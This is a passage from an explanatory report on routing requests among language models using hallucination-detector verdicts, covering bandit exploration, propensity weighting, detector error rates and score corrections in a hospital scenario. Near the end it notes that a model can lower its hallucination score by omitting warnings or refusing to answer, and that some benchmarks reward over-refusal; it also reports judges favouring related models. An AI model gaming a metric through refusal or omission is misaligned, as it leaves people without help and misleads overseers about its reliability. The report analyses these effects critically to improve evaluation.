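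Comparing individual models still doesn't test the router. The vLLM project argues that evaluation should cover the whole system, from request to final answer, and compare it with the best fixed model using the same amount of computing. Otherwise, an apparent gain from routing might come only from using more computing. Testing the whole system also reveals mistakes that a table of model scores can't show. For example, vLLM's roadmap includes an open report that the default domain classifier performs poorly on unfamiliar data. If the classifier labels a question about drug doses as chemistry, the router will use the chemistry scores, however accurate the medical ones are.

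### Do offline tests go out of date?

People who favour live scores reply that benchmarks lack the hospital's own material. Medical exams are typically multiple choice, while a nurse wants a short explanation. Models may also have seen public exam questions in training.

The other objection is that a table made in March describes the models and questions of March, which may since have changed. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, new drugs reach the market, and the hospital may open a children's ward whose questions were never in the test. Live scores adjust to these changes without a new test, but only for models that keep receiving questions.

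An operator can largely make an offline test reflect local traffic by building it from recent requests. The hospital could draw 300 medical questions from last month's log, attach the handbook pages, and give them to every eligible model. At 30 checked answers a day, collecting 300 verdicts on a single model for a live score takes ten days. The offline test can cover every model in an afternoon if enough of them run in parallel. The need to reflect local traffic therefore justifies replacing public benchmarks, but not necessarily routing on live scores.

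Testing a new model on past requests requires their original text, which may contain patient data. vLLM designed the reputation scores to work without keeping raw prompts, and Router Replay has separate settings for what it stores. A hospital that deletes its prompts for privacy can still count verdicts, but it can't give last month's questions to a new model. It would have to write realistic questions by hand or run shadow evaluation as requests arrive, so the argument for live scores is stronger there.

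Live verdicts can also reveal unannounced changes. Suppose B's flag rate on medical questions jumps from 2 to 8 percent after a silent update, and the hospital has set an alarm for six or more flags in 100 checked answers. The alarm would go off in about 82 percent of batches at the new rate, but in only 1.5 percent at the old one. At 30 checked answers a day, a batch takes a little over three days. The alarm could go off because B, the detector or the questions changed, so the hospital would still have to test A and B on the same recent questions before moving traffic.

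vLLM took a similar position on 21 July, six days after the audit. Production results would feed offline training, and live traffic would not silently rewrite the routing policy. The price is delay, since B would keep receiving medical questions until the new tests were finished. A hospital that can't accept this could set a fixed rule in advance, for example that an alarm sends medical questions to A until someone has retested both models.

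## The case for continued exploration

A rule that sends all medical questions to model A after an alarm protects the hospital if B has got worse. But it also stops the verdicts on B, so live traffic can no longer show whether B has recovered. Supporters of exploration would keep sending B a few medical questions. They see a router that learns from its own traffic as an experiment, planned or not, in which the choice of model is the treatment and the verdict is the outcome. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) likewise treats learning from routing logs as a problem of cause and effect. An operator who accepts this view can design the experiment properly by choosing models partly at random and recording the probability of each choice.

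### Bandits and regret

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the contextual bandit, the version of the slot-machine problem introduced earlier. A request arrives with information such as its domain label and difficulty, and the router chooses one model and receives one reward. If the reward is 1 for an answer that HaluGate passes and 0 for one that it flags, the router maximises its reward by minimising flagged answers.

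Regret is the reward that the router loses by not always choosing the best model. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, define it for T requests as:

regret = sum over all T requests of (expected reward of the best model for that request − expected reward of the chosen model)

Suppose HaluGate flags 2 percent of B's medical answers in the long run and 12 percent of A's. Each medical question that goes to A adds 0.10 to regret, so 50 of them add 5, or five more flagged answers than B would have produced. Avoiding exploration can also cause regret. If a new model, D, has a true rate of 1 percent and the router never tries it, regret grows by 1 for every hundred medical questions that B answers.

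A live router can't calculate its own regret, because that requires the true rates of models it didn't choose. Researchers therefore measure regret on benchmarks, where they already have every model's score.

### Three ways to explore

Suppose the hospital has just added D, and HaluGate has flagged one of D's first ten medical answers. The records below are calculated from the prior Beta(1, 19), as before. Given its record, a model's true rate has a 95 percent probability of being above the lower bound.

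| | Flagged | Updated belief | Estimated rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 of 200 | Beta(25, 195) | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| Model B | 4 of 200 | Beta(5, 215) | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Model D | 1 of 10 | Beta(2, 28) | 6.7% | 1.2% |

A router that always picks the lowest estimate would send every question to B and might never try D again.

The simplest alternative is a fixed exploration share, called epsilon-greedy. The router gives, say, 6 percent of requests to a model picked at random and the rest to the current favourite. With three models, A and D each get 2 percent, or about 20 of every 1,000 medical questions. At the long-run rates above, A's share produces about two extra flagged answers in every 1,000 questions, even though A's record is no longer in much doubt. D's record, meanwhile, grows slowly. If the router receives 30 medical questions a day, D would need another five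 months to reach 100 verdicts.

Thompson sampling explores more where the rates are less certain. For each request, the router draws one random rate from each model's Beta distribution and picks the model with the lowest draw. If the draws are 10.8 percent for A, 2.6 percent for B and 1.9 percent for D, the router sends the question to D. If HaluGate passes D's answer, D's distribution becomes Beta(2, 29). With the records in the table, D would get about 15 percent of the questions and A fewer than 1 in 10,000. If D's next 40 answers all passed and B's record stayed the same, D's share would rise to about 44 percent. If HaluGate flagged four of the 40, D's share would fall to about 1.4 percent.

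An upper-confidence rule ranks models by how good they could plausibly be. It is named for problems where higher numbers are better. Lower hallucination rates are better, so the router here picks the model with the smallest lower bound. B gets the next question because its bound of 0.9 percent is below D's 1.2 percent. But as B's record grows, its bound moves up towards its estimate. With 20 flagged answers in 1,000, B's bound would be 1.4 percent, so the next question would go to D. One more flagged answer from D would raise its bound to about 2.8 percent, and questions would go to B again. Standard versions also slowly lower all the bounds as requests accumulate, so that every model is eventually used again.

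Thompson sampling works better than an upper-confidence rule with the periodic snapshots in vLLM's July specification. If the router receives new scores once a day, an upper-confidence rule picks the same model all day, so D could get all of that day's medical questions based on ten verdicts. Thompson sampling would still divide those questions between B and D.

### Why the odds belong in the log

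Random choices also make possible the statistical correction that vLLM allows for old logs. According to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026), the usual log for this purpose holds four things for each interaction: the context, the chosen action, the probability of that choice, and the reward. The method is inverse-propensity weighting, "propensity" being the statistical term for the probability of the choice. It estimates a model's rate across all the requests, including those that went elsewhere:

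estimated rate of a model = (1/n) × sum of v/p over the answers that the model gave

Here n is the number of requests to all models, v is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 for a clean one, and p is the probability with which the router chose the model for that request.

In the earlier example, A received 80 percent of the 1,000 hard questions and 20 percent of the 1,000 easy ones. Suppose the router had assigned the questions at random, with those probabilities.

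| | Weighted flags, easy | Weighted flags, hard | Estimated rate | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 / 0.2 = 50 | 120 / 0.8 = 150 | 200 / 2,000 = 10% | 13% |
| Model B | 48 / 0.8 = 60 | 40 / 0.2 = 200 | 260 / 2,000 = 13% | 8.8% |

The weighting recovers the rates each model would have had on all 2,000 questions and ranks the models correctly. It only requires the log to contain the true probability for each choice, so the operator doesn't need to know which questions were hard.

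The formula fails if a probability was zero. Suppose the router had sent every hard question to A and every easy one to B. B would have answered 1,000 easy questions with p = 1, and HaluGate would have flagged 60. The formula gives 60/2,000, or 3 percent, because the hard questions add nothing to B's sum. B's real rate on the full mix is 13 percent. The operator could easily miss this, because the formula uses only answers that B gave, so it never divides by zero and produces a plausible number with no error message.

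Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. If D has a 1 percent chance of receiving each of 1,000 questions, it gets about ten, and each flag counts as 100. D's estimated rate is then 0 with no flags, 10 percent with one and 20 percent with two. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that every model keeps a minimum probability, which a router can ensure by adding a small fixed exploration share. An upper-confidence rule needs such a share for its log to support weighting, because otherwise the chosen model has a probability of 1 and all the others have 0.

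In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) tested how well a router can learn from this kind of log. One of their benchmarks, SPROUT, has scores for 13 models on 44,241 prompts. For each prompt, they picked one model at random, favoring those that had done well on it, and hid the other models' scores. Their method predicts every model's result and uses weighted outcomes to correct the predictions. With enough data, it is accurate if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right.

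When cost didn't count, a router that ignored the selection scored 66.9, the best corrected router scored 85.0, and a router with access to all the scores reached 86.0. Fitting a separate predictor for each model, with no weighting, already raised the score to 83.3, so the weighting probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The test was also fairly easy, because the odds of keeping one model's score over another's never exceeded about 2.7 to 1. A router that always picks the model it currently rates highest leaves much larger gaps in its log.

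### Experiments with partial feedback

Several groups have built routers that learn from incomplete feedback. They tested these routers on replayed benchmark data rather than with live users, and none used a hallucination detector's verdicts as the reward.

In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one router to handle many trade-offs between quality and cost. Its reward is the benchmark score minus the cost, and the operator can change the weight of each for every request without retraining. GPT-4 rated answers to open-ended tasks, while other answers had to match the right answer exactly. On five familiar tasks, the router averaged 73.6 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for the largest model alone and 65.4 and 63.7 percent for two routers trained with every model's score. On three unfamiliar tasks, the new router averaged 66.1 percent and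 the other two routers 52.5 and 44.6 percent.

The advantage of the router trained on partial feedback must come from other differences between the routers, since anyone with all the scores could ignore most of them. The training also went through the same prompts 100 times and picked a model at random each time, so the router could see several models' results on one prompt. A live router usually gets one attempt at each prompt. Once trained, this router always picks the model it rates highest, so it stops exploring when real users arrive.

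The same paper compared learning methods. The main method, a neural network that learns from randomly sampled choices, scored 0.743. A fixed exploration share scored 0.656, Thompson sampling 0.643 and an upper-confidence rule 0.617. But the three classic rules used a simple linear model of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which way of exploring is best.

In *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, Tsai and Tran (2026) combined a neural network with an upper-confidence rule. Their reward is the benchmark's quality score, reduced more as cost rises. The router processed 36,497 RouterBench samples in 20 batches, choosing among 11 models and learning after each batch. Its average reward was about 0.60, compared with 0.52 for always using the cheapest model and 0.32 for choosing at random. It spent about a third as much as always choosing the best-quality answer, but its answers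 were noticeably worse.

Tsai and Tran's router also has a gate that predicts whether exploring would help on a given request. If the gate stays closed, the router uses the model with the highest predicted reward. This could spare users some pointless exploration. However, Tsai and Tran didn't compare the router with a version that never explores, so it isn't clear how much exploration contributed to the result.

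Preferences are another possible source of feedback. In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), two models answer each query, and the router learns only which answer won. If d is the difference in usefulness between the answers, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), so a difference of 1 gives it a 73 percent chance. The regret for each query is the gap in usefulness between the best model and the average of the two that answered. Neither model can win by getting easier questions, because both answer the same one. Chiang and colleagues point out that users often can't give an absolute score, sometimes because they can't tell whether an answer is correct. That is a serious problem when preferences are used to detect hallucination, because a nurse who can't spot a false dose may well prefer the answer that contains it.

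Their experiments also show that exploration doesn't guarantee learning. They used a form of Thompson sampling on RouterBench and on MixInstruct, another set of model responses. In a preliminary test with general-purpose numerical descriptions of the queries and models, regret kept growing at almost the same pace. It levelled off only after they tuned the descriptions on a small set of earlier queries.

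Sridhar and colleagues fill some of the gaps with surrogate rewards. After the chosen model has answered, a predictor trained on older data estimates how some of the other models would have done. The real reward is a benchmark result that combines accuracy and cost. With ten models and four surrogate rewards per request, the effective number of models to explore falls from ten to two, and the main term in the theoretical limit on regret shrinks by a factor of about 2.2. A second term grows with the surrogates' errors and can cancel the gain, so Sridhar and colleagues also run a bandit that uses only real rewards, and the system learns which of the two to follow. For the hospital, a predictor trained on medical exams could estimate how A would have answered B's questions, but its mistakes on drug doses might differ from question to question, in which case a constant correction would not remove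 them.

Wei, Pal and colleagues consider feedback that is too expensive to collect for every answer, such as a pharmacist's review, which costs more than a HaluGate check. Their router uses an upper-confidence rule for each model and may request only m rewards over T requests. It can select which past answer to check, and gives priority to prompts unlike those it has already covered. They tested this on 60,000 requests from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had judged the responses of several models.

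| Checks (m) | Regret, one model's answer per check | Regret, all six models' answers per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 128 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 74 |

When each check covered one answer, it helped to look back at earlier answers. With 10,000 checks, regret was 1,839, compared with 2,538 for a version that could check only the current answer. Checking all six models at once reduced regret further with fewer judgements. As the last column shows, 1,000 of these checks took 6,000 judgements and left a regret of 673. This favours testing models on the same questions, at least if the operator can afford the extra answers as well as the judgements.

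All these rewards are closer to the truth than HaluGate's verdicts, so the results may not carry over to a router that learns from verdicts.

### What happened to ChatGPT's router

The best-known router trained on live users is the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. OpenAI's short description doesn't mention whether the router explored at random.

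Fortune (2025) reported that users complained of degraded performance, which many blamed on the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. But those models can take minutes to answer, and a source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users. The extra reasoning also cost OpenAI money.

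In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its Free and Go plans to reasoning. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice". Automatic switching continued elsewhere for a time, and OpenAI's help pages explained that with GPT-5.5 the fast setting could still pass complex requests to the reasoning model. By December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro users on the web chose the amount of thinking themselves, while ChatGPT Business still had a setting for automatic extra thinking.

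The episode is weak evidence against exploration, because slow answers and cost seem to have mattered more than any failure to learn. It is better evidence that the choice of reward matters. A router that learns only from hallucination verdicts would favour a model that is rarely wrong, even if it takes three minutes to answer. Chen and colleagues' limits on cost and delay would prevent this, but only if the operator knows how long users are willing to wait.

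### Is exploration fair to users?

The main objection is that exploration means knowingly sending some people's questions to a model that looks worse. A nurse whose question goes to model A has a 12 percent chance of getting a flagged answer instead of 2 percent, and gains nothing from the experiment, which mostly benefits later users.

The objection applies much more to some rules than to others. A rule that explores with a fixed share of questions keeps sending some to A, although A is almost certainly worse than B. Thompson sampling sends its exploratory questions mainly to D, in proportion to the chance that D is better. Under a similar principle, medical trials assign treatments at random only if experts are unsure which is better. Refusing to explore can also harm users. If D's true rate is 5 percent, a trial of 100 questions produces about three extra flagged answers. If it is 1 percent,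 switching from B to D would prevent about ten flagged answers per thousand questions from then on.

One reply is to explore only where mistakes do little harm, so the hospital would experiment on questions about visitor parking but not on those about drug doses. OpenAI applied a related idea in 2025 by using its router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. But a model's answers about parking reveal little about how well it answers medical questions, and the hospital most needs to keep its reliability records on medical questions current.

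Shadow evaluation sends the trial model hidden copies of requests, so nurses don't see its answers, but each copied request must be answered twice. A compromise that needs fewer extra answers is to show D's answer only if HaluGate passes it, and otherwise have B answer the question. The nurse then waits longer after a flag and still sees the many hallucinations that HaluGate misses, so this is a poor safeguard for drug doses.

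Operators can also reduce exploration over time. If the exploration share is 1 divided by the square root of the number of requests so far, it falls to 10 percent at the hundredth request and 1 percent at the ten-thousandth. About 200 of the first 10,000 requests go to exploration. The share can't safely fall to zero, because a model that was worse last year may have improved. But a very low minimum achieves little in a cell with few requests. At 30 medical questions a day, a minimum of 0.5 percent per model gives model A about one question a week, or about 50 verdicts a year. The hospital would learn more from an afternoon of offline testing, which wouldn't involve nurses.

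## Do the verdicts track real hallucination rates?

Exploration and offline testing change which answers get a verdict, but they don't make the verdicts correct. If a detector makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, it can rank the worse model first, no matter how many answers it checks.

### From true rates to flagged rates

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of sound answers that it passes. Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is p. The detector flags a share Se of the hallucinated answers, which adds Se × p to the flagged rate. It also raises false alarms on a share 1 − Sp of the sound answers, which adds (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The flagged rate q is the sum:

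q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives:

q = (Se + Sp − 1)·p + (1 − Sp)

If the detector has the same Se and Sp for every model, the flagged rate rises linearly with the true hallucination rate. Suppose A hallucinates on 5 percent of its medical answers and B on 8 percent, and the detector has Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.97 for both. It flags 6.85 percent of A's answers and 9.16 percent of B's. The true gap of 3 points shrinks by a factor of Se + Sp − 1 = 0.77, to 2.31 points. The router needs more verdicts to distinguish the models, but A still ranks first. The order would reverse only if Se + Sp were below 1, meaning the detector flagged a larger share of sound answers than of hallucinated ones.

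Now suppose the detector is less sensitive to B's errors and also raises fewer false alarms on B's answers.

| | True rate | Se | Sp | Correct flags per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.85% |
| Model B | 8% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 48 | 9.2 | 5.72% |

The router now prefers B, which produces 30 more hallucinated answers per thousand. Collecting more verdicts makes this error more likely. B has the lower flagged rate about 85 percent of the time with a full window of 1,000 verdicts for each model, and almost always with 10,000 each.

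Both differences are needed to reverse the order in this example. With only the lower sensitivity, B's flagged rate would be 7.56 percent, and with only the higher specificity it would be 7.32 percent, both above A's. Specificity has a large effect because most answers are sound. At a true rate of 5 percent, one point of specificity changes the flagged rate as much as 19 points of sensitivity.

The raw rate is too high for some models and too low for others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the bias changes direction. For a hallucination detector, this crossover is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 13 percent with A's values and 2.4 percent with B's. The score makes A look worse than it is because A's true rate is below its crossover, and makes B look better than it is because B's true rate is above its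 crossover.

### How accurate are the detectors?

HaluGate's token classifier is modelled on LettuceDetect, an open-source detector. Kovács and Recski (2025) trained and tested LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 answers in which people marked the passages that the source text didn't support. When they scored whole answers, their larger model's results varied widely by task.

| Task | Share of flags that were correct | Sensitivity |
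|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 66% | 75% |
| Writing text from structured data | 90% | 87% |
| Summarising news | 64% | 56% |
| All tasks | 80% | 78% |

When Kovács and Recski instead measured how much of the marked text the detector found, its sensitivity was only 54 percent and its F1 score was 59 percent, the same F1 that vLLM reports for token-level detection. The figures for whole answers are better partly because a detector can flag an answer by finding just one of its errors. Those figures are also more relevant to a reputation score. HaluGate's figures will differ because its default threshold is 0.8 rather than LettuceDetect's 0.5 and its third model removes some flags. Both features should raise specificity and lower sensitivity, but vLLM reports neither number for the whole pipeline.

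LettuceDetect's specificity can be estimated from the makeup of its test data. In nearly the same data, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, counted 943 hallucinated and 1,732 sound answers. At a sensitivity of 78 percent, LettuceDetect would correctly flag about 736 hallucinated answers. If these are 80 percent of all its flags, it would also wrongly flag about 179 sound answers, or 10 percent of them, which gives a specificity of about 90 percent.

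That false-alarm rate is tolerable on RAGTruth, where over a third of the answers contain a hallucination, but it would be a serious problem at the hospital. With Se = 0.78 and Sp = 0.90, a model with a true hallucination rate of 5 percent gets a score of 13.4 percent, and about seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. A model with a true rate of 2 percent gets 11.4 percent, also mostly from false alarms.

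Differences between tasks could also distort a ranking, even if the detector treats every model alike. If A mostly summarises patient records and B mostly turns test results into text, both are scored under "medicine", but the detector may miss many more of A's errors.

Liu, Xue and colleagues compared five decision models, which choose from a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text, with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model. On the RAGTruth answers, three of the six models were within 0.2 points of each other in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, but they made very different mistakes. The last column applies the formula to a model with a true rate of 5 percent.

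| Detector | Hallucinations missed | False alarms on sound answers | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 6% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 32% |

The same model could therefore have a score of 6 or 32 percent, depending on which of two equally accurate detectors the operator chose. The advantage of pplx for routing is that it costs less than 1 percent as much as GPT-6 Sol on this task and takes about a third of a second instead of two seconds. Sending pplx's least certain cases to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy from 82.7 to 84.6 percent.

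A detector that does well on one kind of error may do badly on another. jev missed 49 percent of the contradictions in one set of documents and 81 percent of those in step-by-step reasoning. When asked to find answers that broke the user's instructions, it wrongly flagged 56 percent of the answers that followed them.

### Does accuracy depend on the model?

Answer length alone could make specificity vary between models. If a detector has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each sound sentence, it will flag about 3 percent of sound three-sentence answers and almost 10 percent of sound ten-sentence answers. A model that writes longer answers would then get a worse score even if it made no more mistakes.

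Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, measured differences in sensitivity. They had each model answer every question 20 times and set each detector's threshold so that it falsely flagged 10 percent of the sound cases. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, a check of how many words the 20 answers shared caught 40 percent of hallucination-prone questions for Mistral-7B and 73 percent for DeepSeek-v2-Lite. If the models' true rates were 12 and 8 percent, the detector would flag 13.6 percent of questions for Mistral and 15.0 percent for DeepSeek, so Mistral would appear more reliable despite hallucinating more often.

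Another agreement check in the same experiment measured how similar the answers were in meaning. It was much more consistent, catching between 61 and 68 percent for all four models, so the size of the problem depends on the detector. The experiment set a separate threshold for each model. If a router used one threshold for all models, their false-alarm rates could differ too.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where judges' verdicts reversed the ranking of two models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but it was 12.7 points lower by Mistral Large's raw verdicts and 11.5 points lower by Gemma 4's. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so an operator relying on the verdicts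 would have had strong but false evidence for choosing Qwen.

These judges were unusually poor at biology. For Gemma 3's answers, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with about 0.68 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth. The judges were also marking exam answers rather than comparing answers with a source text. But in mathematics, where the judges did better and the two models were practically tied, the raw verdicts still put Gemma about 4 points behind.

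*HalluScan* shows how much hallucination rates can vary between domains. Across 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the true rate was 2.5 percent on commonsense questions, 74 percent on general knowledge and 93 percent on science. The science questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to trigger common misconceptions, so the range partly reflects the choice of tests.

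Three of HalluScan's six detection methods gave slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. One was semantic entropy, which checks whether a model's answers agree in meaning. The small models tended to repeat the same misconception when they were wrong and to vary more when they were right. Ranking models with such a detector would place those that hallucinate most at the top.

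Thresholds also transferred badly between domains. When *HalluScan* tuned them on science questions, the average F1 score was 0.82 on general knowledge but 0.06 on commonsense questions, barely better than flagging every answer. The commonsense results are uncertain because they rest on five hallucinated answers, and most operators use much larger models than those tested. Still, operators who apply one threshold to every domain should check that it works in each.

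The evidence for grounded checks is more reassuring. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector that reads the internal activity of a separate observer model. Without tuning for each model, a blended version ranked hallucinated answers above sound ones 86 to 93 percent of the time, depending on which of RAGTruth's six models had written them. Leaving a model's answers out of the training data made little difference on average. The pooled figure for all six models was 92.4 percent, while the average of the separate figures was 89.6 percent. The pooled figure also reflects how well the detector tells unreliable models from reliable ones, so a single published accuracy figure can overstate how well it judges any one model's answers.

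*Does the Ranking Hold?* found that the ranking of detectors changed between families of small models. It recommends testing a detector on the model it will check, which is sensible advice for larger models too.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A detector that is itself a language model may be too lenient toward related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a test in which eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the effect.

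*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' preferences with those of humans and of unrelated judges, and found that most judges preferred related models too strongly. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families. But in the same paper, Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than their quality deserved.

Other results are also mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large judges preferred their smaller relatives more often than other judges did for Gemma (by 3.8 percentage points) and Llama (by 2.6), but less often for Qwen (by 2.8). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT and Gemini judges. In Fiedler's biology test, a Gemma judge underrated a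 Gemma model. Studies of this question must also separate favouritism from the possibility that a judge's relatives really are better, a problem *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

Most of these studies measure preferences or quality ratings, so they don't show how sensitivity and specificity change. But even a small bias could give equally reliable models different scores. Suppose A and B both have a true hallucination rate of 5 percent, and the judge is related to B. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 for A, but 0.70 and 0.98 for B, then A scores 6.85 percent and B scores 5.4 percent. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that isn't competing for the traffic. HaluGate's small classifiers don't belong to any of the competing families, which is an advantage over a judge.

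### What the verdicts leave out

Even a perfect detector would give an incomplete score, because it would check only the answers sent to it, and only for the types of error it was designed to detect.

HaluGate checks answers against the results of tool calls, so whether an answer gets a verdict may depend on the model. If model A looks up a dose in the handbook and model B answers from memory, only A's answer gets a verdict. Answering from memory is riskier, but it keeps B's answers out of the record. HaluGate also misses errors in the tool results themselves.

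Sentinel screens out prompts that don't seem to need fact-checking, which vLLM estimates are about 35 percent of production traffic. The answers to these prompts can still contain factual claims. For example, if a nurse asks for a friendly letter to a patient, Sentinel may treat the request as a writing task and leave a dose in the letter unchecked.

A model can improve its score by omitting information, such as the handbook's warning about liver disease, or by refusing to answer, since "I don't know" contains no claim that could be false. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, excludes such replies from its hallucination count, along with wrong answers that express uncertainty. The definition is reasonable, but it favors models that refuse too often. Suppose a model refuses half of all questions and hallucinates on 8 percent of the rest. It hallucinates in only 4 percent of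 its replies, so it scores better than a model that answers every question and hallucinates on 5 percent of them. Counting only attempted answers would correct the comparison, and reporting the refusal rate separately would show how often the model fails to help.

Adding HaluGate's severity levels to the verdicts wouldn't help much, because the levels measure how a claim relates to the source, not how much harm it could do. A wrong telephone number that contradicts the handbook gets a 4, while an invented dose for a case the handbook doesn't cover gets a 2.

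### Correcting the scores with hand-labelled answers

An operator can estimate a detector's errors by having people label a random sample of answers from each cell. The sample must include answers that the detector passed, since flagged answers alone can't show how many hallucinations it missed. With estimates of Se and Sp, the operator can solve the flagged-rate formula for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

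This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier example, it gives (0.0685 − 0.03)/0.77 = 5 percent for A and (0.0572 − 0.01)/0.59 = 8 percent for B, which restores the correct ranking.

Using one set of Se and Sp estimates for every model saves work but can make the comparison between models less accurate. If the operator uses the averages for A and B, Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.98, the corrected rates are 7.1 percent for A and 5.5 percent for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 1.1 to 1.7 points because the correction divides it by 0.68. The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test, where sharing estimates between the models increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33 points with one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other.

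Separate estimates need enough labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to systems that sometimes recommend items missing from a catalogue. For a film catalogue with only three labelled examples of missing items, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. This can happen at the hospital whenever the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. If HaluGate flags 2 percent of a model's answers and the estimated false-alarm rate is 3 percent, the formula gives a negative number of hallucinations.

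Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, starts from the flagged rate in all the answers and subtracts the detector's average error in the labelled sample, so it doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the detector flagged 7 percent of that sample and people found hallucinations in 5 percent, the method subtracts 2 percentage points from the overall flagged rate. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

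Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for the same number of labels. Assuming a random sample for labelling and a practically unlimited number of verdicts, their formulas give the following requirements for estimating A's true rate of 5 percent to within 2 points with 95 percent confidence.

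| Method | Labels needed for model A |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 580 |
| Hand labels alone, ignoring the detector | about 460 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 370 |
| PPI++ | about 255 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs more labels than counting the hallucinations in the hand-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark. By their formula, if a model's true hallucination rate is 5 percent, a detector would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 96 percent each for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels.

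Lee and colleagues also give an example that needs about 200 labels, but the resulting interval is nearly 10 points wide, too wide to separate A from B. The example assumes 100 labels of each kind. At a hallucination rate of 5 percent, the hospital would have to label about 2,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 hallucinations.

An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it stays accurate when a model's hallucination rate changes, as long as the detector's Se and Sp don't. Suppose an update doubles A's true rate to 10 percent, which raises its flagged rate to 10.7 percent. With the old estimates of Se and Sp, Rogan–Gladen still gives 10 percent. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 8.9 percent, because it subtracts an average error that no longer applies. An operator can therefore reuse old labels with Rogan–Gladen if Se and Sp haven't changed. But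 an update can change the kinds of mistakes a model makes, and with them Se and Sp, and the operator would need new labels to detect that.

Fiedler recommends checking that Se + Sp − 1 is reasonably high for each model and similar across models before trusting any correction. This is hard with small samples. Of 255 randomly chosen answers from A, only about 13 would be hallucinated. If the detector caught 10 of those, its sensitivity could be from about 46 to 95 percent.

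With ten models and fourteen domains, even PPI++ would require about 36,000 labels at A's rates, and a corrected score would still leave out the answers that HaluGate never checked. People can label a random sample of those too, and record omissions, needless refusals and severity at the same time. Labeling only where a wrong ranking would do real harm is more realistic. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that A is better than B on medical questions, the hospital would need about 570 labels per model with PPI++. At two minutes per answer, labeling both models' answers would take a pharmacist 38 hours.

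## Is a score per model and domain stable enough to route on?

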